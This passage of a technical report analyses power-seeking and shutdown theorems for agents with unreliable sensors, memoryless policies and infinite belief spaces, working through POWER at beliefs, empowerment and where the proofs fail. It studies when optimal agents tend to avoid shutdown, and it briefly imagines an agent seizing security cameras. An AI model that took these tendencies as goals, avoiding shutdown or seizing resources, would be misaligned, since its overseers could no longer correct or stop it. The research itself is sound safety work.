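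Since m can be arbitrarily close to 1, some orbit favours Stop for any imperfect sensor. The orbit of rewards 1, 1 and 0 favours Stop for every q below 1, because Stop is better in the two arrangements where z and one exit have a reward of 1, and Go is better only in the one where z has a reward of 0. With a perfect sensor, Stop and Go would tie in the first two arrangements.

With goals of this kind, the agent has one outcome to avoid and little preference among the rest. Go exposes it to that outcome whenever the sensor errs. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, describe a similar system. In two states that look the same, one action gives a high reward and another a large penalty, but which is which depends on the state. A third action gives a moderate penalty in both and leads to a state where every action gives a high reward.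 An agent that can't tell the two states apart may do better by taking the third action, which an agent that sees the state never needs.

### How much of the average tendency remains

The guarantee covers every orbit, so one bad orbit is enough to destroy it. The average over goals changes much more slowly. Suppose the three rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For a given value v of Go, the reward at z exceeds v with probability 1 − v. The higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3, so the probability that Stop is optimal is

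1 − [q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3] = (2 − q)/3.

The probability that Stop wins is 1/3 with a perfect sensor, 0.4 at q = 0.8 and 1/2 with a useless sensor. The same formula follows from the orbits. Stop always wins when z has the highest reward, which happens with probability 1/3. When z has the middle reward, Stop wins if m exceeds q, and m is uniform between 0 and 1 when the rewards are drawn uniformly. At q = 0.8, a goal with uniformly drawn rewards has an 80% chance of belonging to an orbit that favours Go.

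Whether the tendency stops at one half depends on the distribution. If D draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves D unchanged, so D is the only member of its orbit. Turner and colleagues point out in an appendix that any inequality that holds for "most" distributions must therefore hold for D itself. If Go's options contained a copy of Stop's, Stop could not be more likely than Go to be optimal under any such D.

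Aliasing removes that protection too. Suppose each final state carries a loss drawn independently from an exponential distribution, which makes most losses small and a few very large. Among three such losses, the gap between the two smallest is on average half the gap between the two largest. Middle rewards therefore tend to lie near the best one, and m exceeds q with probability 2(1 − q)/(2 − q). Stop is then optimal with probability

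1/3 + 2(1 − q)/(3(2 − q)).

That gives 4/9 at q = 0.8, ½ at q = 2/3 and 5/9 at q = ½. So if goals are mostly about avoiding rare disasters, an agent whose sensor is right less than two thirds of the time is more likely to do best by stopping. For continuous distributions symmetric about their centre, such as the uniform distribution, the probability never exceeds one half.

When an imperfect sensor makes Stop the better choice, its advantage is limited. If z has the middle reward, Stop is ahead of Go by

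b − qa − (1 − q)c = (1 − q)(a − c) − (a − b),

which is less than (1 − q)(a − c). In every orbit with three different rewards, then, Go is either better than Stop or behind by less than that amount in 4 of the 6 permutations. In the second orbit of the table the limit is 2, and Stop is ahead by 1. So here an "almost similar" option set gives nearly the same guarantee as a copy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1 − q. But an agent that always picks the best option will still choose Stop for a small advantage.

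### When aliasing does no harm

Aliasing preserves the symmetry if it affects both branches alike. If Stop led to a second pair of rooms with the same sensor and two exits of its own, swapping the two pairs of exits would turn each option set into the other, and neither choice could be optimal under more permutations than the other.

An imperfect sensor can be good enough when shutdown is also imperfect. Suppose Stop leads to z with probability p and to a standby state w otherwise. Swapping z with g1 and w with g2 turns Stop's option into a lottery that gives g1 with probability p and g2 with probability 1 − p. If the sensor is right with probability q, and p lies between 1 − q and q, the agent can produce the same lottery after Go by aiming for g1 some of the time and for g2 the rest. A sensor that is right 80% of the time can match a shutdown that works 80% or 70% of the time, but not one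 that works 90% of the time. With p = q = 0.8 and rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Go is better in 16 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards to the four states, and Stop is better in 8.

Extra looks can also help if the agent can consult the sensor as often as it likes before choosing an exit, without penalty, and the errors are independent. At q = 0.8, each report changes the odds by a factor of 4. If the agent waits until the sensor has named one room three more times than the other, it will be right with probability 64/65. With any fixed number of looks, some orbits still favour Stop, because m can be larger than 64/65 or any other number below 1. Without a deadline, the agent can get as close to certainty as it wants. The swap argument allows limits, so Go wins 4 to 2 again if we compare Stop with the best value that plans starting with Go can approach. If a wiring fault makes the sensor keep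 repeating the same error, looking again won't help.

The simplest remedy is an outcome that doesn't depend on the hidden state. If each room also has a back door that leads to a fourth terminal state h, the agent still can't tell x from y, but it can guarantee h by taking the back door. Swapping z and h turns Stop's option into one that the agent has after Go, so no orbit favours Stop, whatever q is.

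In general, the number of copies of Stop is n, the number of final states that the agent can guarantee after Go despite its ignorance, provided that Stop is a single shutdown state that the agent can enter for certain. States that the agent can reach only with luck are not included in n. At least n times as many permutations favour Go as favour Stop, by the argument given earlier for a fixed deadline. In the original problem, n is 2 with a perfect sensor and 0 with an imperfect one, and the back door raises each of these by 1.

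The rule gives only a minimum for the ratio, and the true value can be higher. With the back door, q = 0.8 and rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Go is better in 18 of the 24 permutations and Stop in 6. With rewards of 10, 9, 1 and 0, the split is 14 to 10. Even when n = 0, it's possible that no orbit favours Stop. For example, suppose that after Go the agent picks two of three final states and a fair coin decides between them. The agent can't guarantee reaching any of the three. But when z has the lowest or second-lowest of four different rewards, the best two of the other states have a higher average reward than z, so Go is better. This happens in half of the permutations, so Stop can't be better in a majority.

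### Agents that react only to the current observation

All the agents so far could remember their observations. A memoryless agent chooses each action from the latest observation alone, though it may randomize. Lacking memory makes no difference in the original unreliable-sensor problem, because there is only one report, but it matters once the agent can look again.

Suppose a memoryless agent is aiming for g1 with q = 0.8. Let u be the probability that it goes left after a report of x, and v the probability that it goes right after a report of y; otherwise it looks again. If it is in x, the odds that it leaves by the correct exit are 4u to v. If it is in y, they are 4v to u. Changing the ratio of u to v improves the odds in one room and worsens them in the other, and the average chance of success peaks at 0.8 when u = v. Sometimes choosing the other exit after a report doesn't help either.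 The memoryless agent therefore gains nothing from unlimited free looks, which would let an agent with memory get as close to certainty as it likes.

A second example shows what forgetting does to the set of options. Let Go lead into a corridor with two junctions that look the same. Turning off at the first leads to g1, turning off at the second leads to g2, and going straight on at both leads to g3. (Decision theorists know this kind of problem as the absent-minded driver.) A memoryless agent must turn off with the same probability p at both junctions, so it reaches g1, g2 and g3 with probabilities

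p, p(1 − p) and (1 − p)².

An agent without memory can guarantee g1 with p = 1 and g3 with p = 0, but it can't guarantee g2. If only g2 has a reward, say of 1, then p = 1 and p = 0 both earn nothing. The best rule turns off half the time and earns ¼ on average, while an agent with memory would earn 1.

The guaranteed-outcomes rule still applies, with n = 3 for the remembering agent and n = 2 for the memoryless one. With rewards of 10, 9, 1 and 0 on the four final states, the remembering agent does better with Go in 18 of the 24 permutations. The memoryless agent does better with Go in 16, exactly the two-to-one ratio the rule guarantees. The two permutations that account for the difference have 9 at z and 10 at g2, which the memoryless agent can reach with a probability of at most ¼.

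*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves that the best memoryless policy may have to be random, using an example with two hidden states that produce the same observation. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives R in one state gives −R in the other. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the state earns a total discounted reward of 10. A memoryless agent with a fixed action earns at best 1 − 9 = −8, because after at most one success it repeats the wrong action forever. Choosing by coin toss at every step earns 0 on average. An agent that can keep track of time can earn at least 8 by alternating the two actions. All these totals are proportional to R, so the loss from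 confusing just two states can be arbitrarily large.

### The shape of the memoryless option set

In the corridor, a 50% chance each of g1 and g3 is an average of two options, but no memoryless rule produces it, because any p strictly between 0 and 1 also gives g2 some probability. The option set is a curve that doesn't contain the straight line between its ends.

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) describes the general shape of the set of possible state-action frequencies, which are normalised visit distributions with a separate entry for each action in each state. Reward is again linear in these frequencies. In a fully observed MDP, the possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies. Random policies only produce mixtures of the corners, so an optimal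 agent never needs them. For memoryless agents under partial observability, the frequencies must also satisfy polynomial equations and inequalities (theorem 16), which generally produce curved boundaries.

The simplest case is an agent that sees nothing and has two actions. It must use the same mix of actions in every state. If η(s, a) is the frequency of taking action a in state s, then for any two states

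η(s₁, a₁) η(s₂, a₂) = η(s₁, a₂) η(s₂, a₁).

We can check this with the example from Singh and colleagues. In the long run, always taking a₁ keeps the agent in one state, say s₁, and always taking a₂ keeps it in s₂. An even mixture of the two would have η(s₁, a₁) = η(s₂, a₂) = ½ and zeros elsewhere. The left side would be ¼ and the right side 0, so the mixture is impossible and the set is not convex. Montúfar and colleagues had already noted in 2015 that such sets are generally not convex, and divided them into convex pieces to determine how much randomness an optimal policy needs.

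The amount of aliasing limits how much an optimal memoryless policy needs to randomise. Müller and Montúfar prove that some optimal memoryless policy is deterministic at every observation that reveals the state. At other observations, according to earlier results they cite, the policy needs to randomise over at most as many actions as there are states that could have produced the observation.

### What this does to the proofs

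The first step to fail is the use of a finite list of options, which covers only deterministic rules. For a memoryless agent in the corridor, this list omits the rule with p = ½, which is the only optimal rule when only g2 has a reward. The option set must therefore include random rules, which makes it infinite. For discount rates below 1, it still has a best member for every reward function, because the value varies continuously with the rule's probabilities and these range over a closed and bounded set. The continuity follows from Müller and Montúfar's result that the value is a ratio of two polynomials in those probabilities.

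A copy still gives the inequality when the option set isn't convex. Averages never raise the highest value in the set, so it doesn't matter whether the agent can carry out the mixtures. The test for a copy that compares two sensors also still works if the agent can randomise, because a memoryless agent can then add noise to each report as it arrives.

Curved option sets do make the best rule harder to find. If g1, g2 and g3 have rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9, turning off at once earns 1. A rule that always goes straight on earns 0.9, and small increases in p make it earn less, so a search that improves p step by step from there will stay at a reward of 0.9. If z has a reward of 0.95, an agent using this search would choose Stop although its best rule starts with Go. Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, find that isolated local optima of this sort are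 a consequence of partial observability.

A more serious problem is the definition of an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues define average-optimal policies as those that do best from every state at once, and such policies always exist in an MDP. Singh and colleagues show that they may not exist for memoryless agents under discounting. If one action is best in one of two look-alike states and another action is best in the other, no memoryless policy maximises the value of both. The same conflict arises for average reward when the choice is irreversible. In the unreliable-sensor problem with a useless report, going left is best from x and worst from y when g1 has the higher reward. The set of policies that are optimal from every state can therefore be empty, and a theorem about how often its members choose Go would then apply to no policies.

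We can repair the definition by fixing a starting belief and asking which policies do best from there. The best memoryless policy may then change with the starting belief, as Anderson and Montúfar also find. Singh and colleagues prefer average reward, which doesn't depend on the start if every policy lets the agent get from any state to any other. Müller and Montúfar likewise assume in their average-reward results that each policy has only one long-run distribution. Permanent shutdown violates both assumptions whenever the agent could have settled somewhere else, so the definition still needs a starting belief for shutdown problems.

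The last difficulty is that a memoryless agent can't choose its first action separately from later ones if the first observation returns. An agent with memory can commit to Go now and choose freely later, but a memoryless agent has to follow the same rule wherever it sees the same observation. If the starting point looked just like the two junctions in the corridor, with Stop as the turning there, the agent would turn off with the same probability at all three places. It could guarantee z by always turning off and g3 by never turning off, but nothing else. The guaranteed ratio would fall to one to one, and the comparison would be between whole rules instead of first actions.

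## Measuring power at a belief state

POWER, the average optimal value at a state, assumes that the agent sees which state it is in. An agent in the unreliable-sensor problem may have two working exits and still be unable to choose where it ends up, so its POWER must depend on its belief. The definitions, proofs and figures below are this report's own unless a source is named.

### From states to beliefs

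As before, let D be a distribution over reward functions R on the hidden states. For each R, let V(b) be the best value that an agent with memory can get from belief b. Then

POWER(b, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(b) − Σₛ b(s) R(s)],

where E is the average over D. The subtracted term is now the expected current reward. If the agent always sees the state, every belief puts probability 1 on one state and this is the POWER of that state. Being certain now isn't enough for the two to agree, because the agent may lose track later. Before choosing Go, for example, the agent in the sensor problem knows exactly where it is, but one step later it doesn't know which room it has entered.

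Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, discusses a simple way to estimate V(b), which is to pretend that the agent will see everything. The estimate is the average of the fully observed values V(s), weighted by the belief. It is never too low, since an agent can't do better with less information. Subtracting the current reward from both sides and averaging over D gives

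POWER(b, γ) ≤ Σₛ b(s) POWER(s, γ),

where POWER(s, γ) belongs to an agent that faces the same dynamics but sees the state at every step. The right-hand side will be called the ceiling at b.

### A free observation never lowers expected POWER

For each reward function, V is convex in the belief and the expected current reward is linear, so their difference is convex. Averaging over D keeps it convex. An observation o turns b into a new belief bₒ, and these new beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the observations, average to b. Therefore

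Σₒ Pr(o) POWER(bₒ, γ) ≥ POWER(b, γ).

The observation has to be free, meaning that it takes no time, leaves the hidden state alone and closes off no options.

An observation can lower an agent's POWER. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in a room with two labelled exits or in a locked room, and every final state has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If only long-run reward counts, the agent's POWER is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × ½ = 7/12. Its POWER drops to ½ if it learns that the room is locked and rises to 2/3 if it learns that the room is open. The average is still 7/12, because the observation doesn't help the agent choose an exit.

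The inequality holds for each reward function before averaging, so proving it doesn't require symmetry in the environment or counting permutations. If the agent can make a free observation or skip it, observing is at least as good under every reward function on the hidden states. It is strictly better whenever no single plan is best after every possible observation. The power-seeking theorems give a weaker result, since shutdown is always optimal for some goals. POWER and optimality also agree here, although in general an action can lead to more POWER and be optimal less often.

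*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives a similar proof for two sensors, one more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense. It uses costs, so its value function is concave and the inequality is reversed. Both results fail for goals that reward the agent for staying uncertain, because those goals are about beliefs.

### POWER in the unreliable-sensor problem

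In the sensor problem, Stop leads to z, Go leads to one of two look-alike rooms with exits to g1 and g2, and a report names the right room with probability q. Suppose again that the three final rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that only the long run counts. After Stop the agent has one possible outcome, so its POWER is ½. After Go it gets the better exit with probability q and the worse one otherwise, so its POWER is

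q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = (1 + q)/3.

This is ½ for a useless sensor, 0.6 at q = 0.8 and 2/3 for a perfect sensor.

Go has at least as much POWER as Stop here, not only under the uniform distribution but whenever D draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution. The averages of the better and worse exit rewards then sum to twice the average of a single draw, so Go's POWER exceeds Stop's by (q − ½) times the average difference between the two exit rewards. This applies even to the rare-disaster goals discussed earlier, in which each final state has an exponentially distributed loss. These losses lack the upper bound that Turner and colleagues' definition requires, but their averages are finite. With a mean loss of 1 and q = 0.6, Stop has a POWER of −1 and Go has −0.9, yet Stop is optimal about 52% of the time. Go has the higher average because its advantage when it is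 better tends to be larger than Stop's advantage when Stop is better.

For other distributions, Stop can have more POWER. If D puts all its probability on one reward function, POWER is the optimal long-run reward under that function. At q = 0.8, four of the six orderings of the rewards 10, 9 and 0 therefore give Stop more POWER and two give it less, the same split as for optimality. Extending POWER to beliefs therefore doesn't restore the theorems about "most" distributions when aliasing has destroyed the copy.

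Now make the report optional. Once in a room, the agent can either read the sensor and then choose an exit, or choose an exit straight away. Without the report, either exit leads to g1 or g2 with equal probability, so POWER is ½. Reading the sensor first raises it by

(1 + q)/3 − ½ = (2q − 1)/6,

or 0.1 at q = 0.8. For a single goal, the gain is what *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) calls the expected value of perfect observation, which it proves is never negative in a one-stage decision. The increase in POWER is the average of that quantity over goals.

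The baseline is an agent that skips the report. An agent that can still look already has a POWER of (1 + q)/3, because POWER assumes that the agent will use its opportunities well.

### Is looking a way of seeking power?

Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. If we replace states with beliefs, reading the sensor seeks more POWER than ignoring it, even though reading it changes nothing in the rooms or the exits.

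There is a good case for accepting this verdict, because if power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, the agent that reads the report has more of it. Harris, who ran experiments on POWER in grid worlds, asks what someone should do now if they don't yet know what they will want later. The answer includes saving money, making friends, and learning about subjects that may become important.

A measure that ignores information also gives strange results. Turner and colleagues use a lottery as an example. Some policy has the player choose the ticket that wins, yet we wouldn't normally call the player powerful for that reason. Suppose one of n tickets wins, the buyer can also decline to play, and the two outcomes, winning and not winning, have independent uniform rewards. A buyer who can see which ticket wins has a POWER of 2/3. A buyer who can't see it has

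½ + 1/(6n),

which for a million tickets is practically ½. Turner and colleagues' own remedy is to replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, an agent learns how to reach more of five terminal states, and its POWER rises from the average of one random draw to the average best of three and then of five. With uniform rewards, those averages are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6. They describe this as gaining power, although the environment stays the same throughout.

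The objection is that the measure now mixes control over the world with knowledge of it. An agent that always knows its room, but whose exits lead to the wrong place 20% of the time, has a POWER of 0.6. So does an agent with reliable exits and a sensor that is right 80% of the time, even though the first agent needs more reliable exits and the second needs a better sensor. The mixture also matters for concerns about power-seeking. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, whereas reading a sensor takes nothing from other agents.

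A measure of what an agent can achieve should include the agent's information. But a rise in POWER at a belief state is a poor warning sign by itself, because it could come from seizing a power station or from reading a thermometer.

### Separating knowledge from control

We can use the ceiling to tell these cases apart. The gap at b is the ceiling minus POWER, which is the amount of POWER the agent loses by not seeing the state. The ceiling is linear in the belief, so a free observation leaves its expected value unchanged. Any gain in expected POWER from the observation therefore comes from a smaller expected gap.

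For any two actions, then, the difference in expected POWER is the difference in expected ceilings minus the difference in expected gaps. At q = 0.8, the sensor problem gives these values:

| Choice | POWER | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Go, then choose an exit without the report | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Go, then choose an exit after reading the report | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.067 |

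Going in without reading the report raises the ceiling by 1/6 but doesn't change POWER, because the agent gains two exits but can't tell them apart. Reading the report adds 0.1 to POWER without changing the ceiling.

Hauskrecht also discusses a tighter bound, which splits the gap further. It assumes that the agent chooses its current action without seeing the state but sees everything from the next step on. The distance from the ceiling down to this bound, averaged over D, is the loss from not knowing the state now, and the rest of the gap is the loss from not seeing it later. The whole gap in the room comes from not knowing the current state, because the agent has no choices left after the exit. Before Go, the agent knows where it is, so all of the loss comes from not seeing later states.

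The split identifies how an agent's position has improved, but not whether its actions harmed anyone. Suppose an agent takes over a building's security cameras only to see what they show. An agent that already saw the full state would gain nothing from the pictures, so the ceiling stays the same and the gain counts entirely as knowledge. The people who ran the cameras may still object to the takeover.

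### When information costs options

Gathering information can lower POWER if it has drawbacks, such as delay. Hauskrecht gives the example of a physician who can either order more tests or treat a patient immediately. The disease may get worse if the time for effective treatment passes.

The same thing can happen in the sensor problem. Suppose each room again has a back door to a fourth final state h, but the door locks while the agent is reading the sensor. An agent that reads the report has only the two ordinary exits left and a POWER of (1 + q)/3. An agent that skips it can take the back door or gamble on an ordinary exit. If the gamble is worth m, the better of m and a uniform reward at h averages (1 + m²)/2. Since m is the mean of two uniform draws, m² averages 7/24, and POWER without the report is

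(1 + 7/24)/2 = 31/48 ≈ 0.646.

Reading the sensor therefore lowers POWER unless q is above 15/16. At q = 0.8, the sensor's report shrinks the gap between POWER and its ceiling from about 0.104 to 0.067. But losing the door lowers the ceiling from 0.75 to 0.667, so POWER falls from 0.646 to 0.6.

An action can earn less reward without removing options. In a maze that Hauskrecht uses for testing, a move that doesn't hit a wall earns 4 points and a check for walls earns 2. POWER averages over rewards on states, so it wouldn't reflect this fixed difference between actions.

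### Empowerment

An older measure, empowerment, includes the agent's sensors in its definition. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) defines it as the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent could send from its actuators to its own sensors through the environment. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can bring about (Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment*, 2013).

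Empowerment also rises when the agent knows more about its situation. According to Salge and colleagues, empowerment calculated with no information about the current state is at most the average with partial information, which is at most the average with full information. Suppose the agent in the sensor problem can see where it ends up after leaving a room. Without the report, its choice of exit has no effect on the probabilities of g1 and g2, so its empowerment is 0 bits. With q = 0.8, the choice acts like a message that gets reversed 20% of the time, and empowerment is about 0.28 bits. With a perfect report, empowerment is 1 bit. POWER also rises across these three cases, from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.667.

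Unlike POWER, empowerment depends on what the agent sees after it acts. If the agent never finds out where it ended up, its empowerment is 0 for every q, but its POWER is unchanged. In the extreme case of the coin in the closed box, with the machine on, an agent that can turn the coin either way without ever seeing it has a POWER of 2/3 and no empowerment. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a robot can push a box but has no sensor that registers the box's location. POWER at a belief counts information only if it helps the agent choose, whereas empowerment also requires the agent to perceive the result. POWER is the better fit for goals about the world, such as those in a will.

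Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment requires a fixed number of steps. In one of their small environments, its value keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. Empowerment also leaves out goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study fully observed problems in which an assistant tries to increase a person's power. They prove that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer an interface with broad influence over things that are irrelevant to all of the person's possible goals, even if another interface would let the person achieve all of those goals.

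The choice of sensor can partly make up for empowerment's lack of goals. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. D plays a similar role in POWER because it can give equal rewards to states that differ only in irrelevant ways. But D can change without affecting what the agent observes, while changing the sensor alters both what matters and what the agent can perceive.

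## What infinite belief spaces break and what can be repaired

POWER averages the best values an agent can achieve, and the "most" relation compares two counts. In a finite MDP, the best values always exist and the counts are always finite. Neither is guaranteed in a POMDP, where an agent may reach infinitely many beliefs by repeating a single action. The theorems weaken only a little when the discount rate is below 1, but the average-reward results, including those about shutdown, weaken more. The proofs and figures below were worked out for this report unless a source is named.

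### Infinite orbits

Return to the machine that the agent can switch off for good, with its coin in a closed box. The coin now starts heads up, and the levers are gone. While the machine is on, the agent can shake the box, which turns the coin over with probability ¼, or wait. After n shakes, it assigns heads a probability of

½ + (½)ⁿ⁺¹,

which gives 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on. The agent can stop shaking at any time, so it can settle in any of infinitely many beliefs, as well as in the belief that the machine is off.

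Suppose goals are rewards on beliefs, and consider a goal that gives these beliefs the rewards 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … in some order. In the long run, switching off is best only if "off" has the reward of 1. Infinitely many rearrangements put the 1 there, because the other rewards can come in any order, and infinitely many put it somewhere else. These two sets have the same size, in the sense that we can match their members one to one.

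Turner and colleagues define "most" by comparing the sizes of two such sets. The swap argument still proves that leaving the machine on is best at least as often as switching it off, but under this definition the reverse is now also true. A three-to-one guarantee wouldn't help, because three times an infinite number is the same infinite number.

Choosing a rearrangement at random doesn't solve this problem, because each belief would have to be equally likely to receive the 1, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one.

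Another idea is to rearrange only the rewards of "off" and the first n other beliefs, and then let n grow. "Off" has the highest of these rewards in 1/(n + 1) of the arrangements, which shrinks to zero. But if the agent has to choose between two such machines, how often each is best depends on the order in which we list the beliefs. If the list alternates between the left and right machines, each is best equally often. If it takes two beliefs from the left for every one from the right, the left machine is best twice as often. Both lists eventually include every belief, and the "most" relation gives no reason to prefer either.

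### Random rewards on beliefs

If we draw every state's reward independently from the same distribution, the resulting joint distribution is the only member of its orbit, so we don't need to count orbit members. The beliefs an agent can reach from a fixed starting belief can be listed, so we can make an independent draw for each one. But POWER then stops being informative. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, some of the infinitely many draws come as close to 1 as we like, so the agent's long-run POWER is 1 with the machine on and ½ with it off. It would still be 1 if the machine could only shake the box twice at a time, even though the agent would lose every second belief.

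If every belief in the simplex gets its own independent draw, even the random rewards are badly behaved, because their randomness disappears when they are averaged over an interval of beliefs. Let x be the probability of heads and R(x) the reward at that belief, with mean μ and a positive, finite variance. The expected square of the average of R(x) − μ over an interval equals the average covariance between R(x) and R(y) over all pairs of beliefs x and y in the interval. The covariance is zero unless x = y, and the pairs with x = y form the diagonal of a square, which has no area. So the expected square is zero, and the average reward over the interval is exactly μ with probability 1.

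This holds simultaneously for all intervals with rational endpoints. A function whose average over every such interval is μ must equal μ almost everywhere. The reward at almost every belief would then equal μ with probability 1, which contradicts the positive variance.

The calculation swaps the order of two averages, one over beliefs and one over random draws. This is valid if R is jointly measurable, meaning measurable as a function of the belief and the random outcome together. Independent rewards on a continuum therefore can't be jointly measurable, and an expression such as "the expected average reward over this region of beliefs" may be undefined.

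Rewards on the hidden states avoid all these problems. Their orbits are finite, and D is an ordinary distribution over N numbers. Nearby beliefs automatically get similar rewards. In the shaken-coin example, the hidden states are off, heads and tails. The agent can guarantee heads by waiting, and it can bring the long-run share of heads down to ½ by shaking forever. Leaving the machine on is better in 4 of the 6 permutations of the rewards 10, 1 and 0, and in 3 of the 6 permutations of 10, 9 and 0. From here on, goals are rewards on hidden states.

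### Best options when the agent discounts

The set of plans can be infinite even when orbits are finite. When Turner extended the theorems to observation histories, he assumed that the agent has finitely many options. He warned that in infinite sets, maxima become suprema and it isn't clear how to define a non-dominated option, so a few key results break. Both problems can be solved when the discount rate is below 1.

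To show that a best plan exists, we start with any sequence of deterministic plans from a fixed starting belief. Because there are countably many histories and finitely many actions, we can list the histories and pick a subsequence of plans that all choose the same action after the first history, then a subsequence of those that also agree after the second, and so on. We then form a new sequence from the first plan of the first subsequence, the second plan of the second, and so on. After any given history, the action these plans choose eventually stops changing, and the final actions make up a limiting plan.

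If a plan agrees with the limiting plan for the first n steps, the entries of their visit distributions differ by at most 2γⁿ/(1 − γ) in total. This bound goes to zero as n grows, so the visit distributions converge to one that the agent can bring about, and the set of visit distributions is closed. The set is also bounded, since the entries of each distribution sum to 1/(1 − γ). A closed and bounded set in N dimensions is compact, so the value x · r reaches a maximum on it. Random plans only add averages of these distributions, and the set remains compact.

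So every supremum in the swap argument is a maximum when γ is below 1, even when the agent's first action is fixed. The weaker kind of copy, which allowed averages and limits, is also no longer needed, because averages and limits are now options too.

An option is non-dominated if it is the only best one for some reward function. Geometers call such a point of a convex set exposed. This definition works for infinite sets, but Turner and colleagues also rely on every reward function having a non-dominated option among its best options (lemma E.10). They prove this by changing the reward vector slightly to break ties. With finitely many options, those that aren't among the best fall short by at least some fixed margin, so a small enough change can't make one of them the best. With infinitely many, the margins can be arbitrarily small, so no change is guaranteed to be small enough.

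The lemma can fail for an infinite set. One example is the shape of a running track, with two straight sides and two semicircular ends. If the reward vector points directly outward from one of the straight sides, all the points on that side tie for best. None of them is exposed, not even the two where the side meets the curves, because each is best only for that one direction.

A slightly weaker result is enough. The best value m(X, r) is a convex function of r in N dimensions, so it has a gradient at almost every r. Wherever the gradient exists, it equals the best option, so there is only one. We can therefore find reward vectors as close to r as we like whose best options are exposed, and the values of those options under r come as close as we like to the best value. So leaving out every dominated option never changes the supremum.

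The second half of proposition 6.6, which gives conditions under which the reverse relation fails, also still holds. Suppose B contains a copy of A and has an exposed option outside the copy. Under some reward vector, that option beats everything in the copy, and by continuity B also beats the copy under all nearby reward vectors. If rewards under D are independent and uniform, B therefore has a strictly higher average best value than A. Since D is the only distribution in its orbit, it is false that A is at least as good for most distributions.

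In a finite MDP, an option that is non-dominated at one discount rate is non-dominated at all of them, but this does not carry over to belief MDPs. Turner and colleagues prove the finite result by using the optimal values under the old reward function to build a new one that makes the same policies optimal at the new discount rate. In a belief MDP, the optimal values are convex in the belief but usually not linear, so the same formula usually gives a reward on beliefs that no reward on hidden states can reproduce. It's safer to fix the discount rate before asking which options are non-dominated.

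Even very small problems can have infinitely many undominated options. In the unreliable-sensor problem, suppose the agent can look as often as it likes. Each look takes one step and names the correct room with probability 0.8. Suppose also that g1 is worth 1, g2 is worth −M, and the two rooms are worth 0. Once the sensor has named one room k more times than the other, the odds that this room is the correct one are 4ᵏ to 1. Leaving is worthwhile only if 4ᵏ exceeds M. As M grows, the agent needs a larger lead before leaving, so no finite list of plans contains a best plan for every M.

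### Where the average-reward proofs fail

Theorem 6.13 and corollary 6.14, which concern long-run outcomes and shutdown, require that an optimal policy exist at each discount rate γ and that the set of optimal policies stop changing as γ approaches 1. In a finite MDP it does, by lemma E.35. Each policy's visit distribution is a rational function of γ, and Turner and colleagues cite a 1968 result by Lippman that two such functions can overtake each other at most 2|S| + 1 times, where |S| is the number of states. There are finitely many pairs of policies, so the set of optimal policies changes only finitely often.

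A POMDP has infinitely many plans. In the sensor problem, if g1 now has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, the best plan is to look until the sensor has indicated one room k more times than the other, then take the exit that leads from that room to g1. The table gives the best k and the agent's POWER on entering a room if D puts all its probability on this goal.

| Discount rate | Best lead k | Chance of reaching g1 | POWER | Shortfall from 1, divided by 1 − γ |
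|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.941 | 0.812 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 0.985 | 0.938 | 6.2 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 9.2 |

As γ approaches 1, delay matters less while a larger lead always improves the odds, so the best lead grows without limit and no single plan stays best. At γ = 1 there is no best plan, because every finite lead leaves some chance of error. The plans in the table approach the plan of looking forever, but an agent that looks forever never leaves the room and earns 0.

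This seriously weakens the shutdown results if we keep the original definition, by which a policy is average-optimal only if it achieves the highest possible average reward. With the rooms kept at 0, there are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to z, g1 and g2. In two of these, z has the 3 and Stop is optimal. In the other four, an exit state has the 3, but no plan is certain to reach it, so no plan is optimal. Go is optimal in none of the six, although plans that start with Go earn more than Stop in those four.

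The bound on how fast POWER changes with γ also fails. Turner and colleagues prove that this bound holds for finite MDPs, all the way up to γ = 1. Their proof takes the largest rate of change over all policies, which is finite because there are finitely many policies. Here the ratio in the last column of the table grows without limit. The agent needs a number of looks roughly proportional to log(1/δ) to bring its error rate down to a small δ, so the total loss from errors and delay shrinks more slowly than 1 − γ.

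### Near-optimal plans and finite memory

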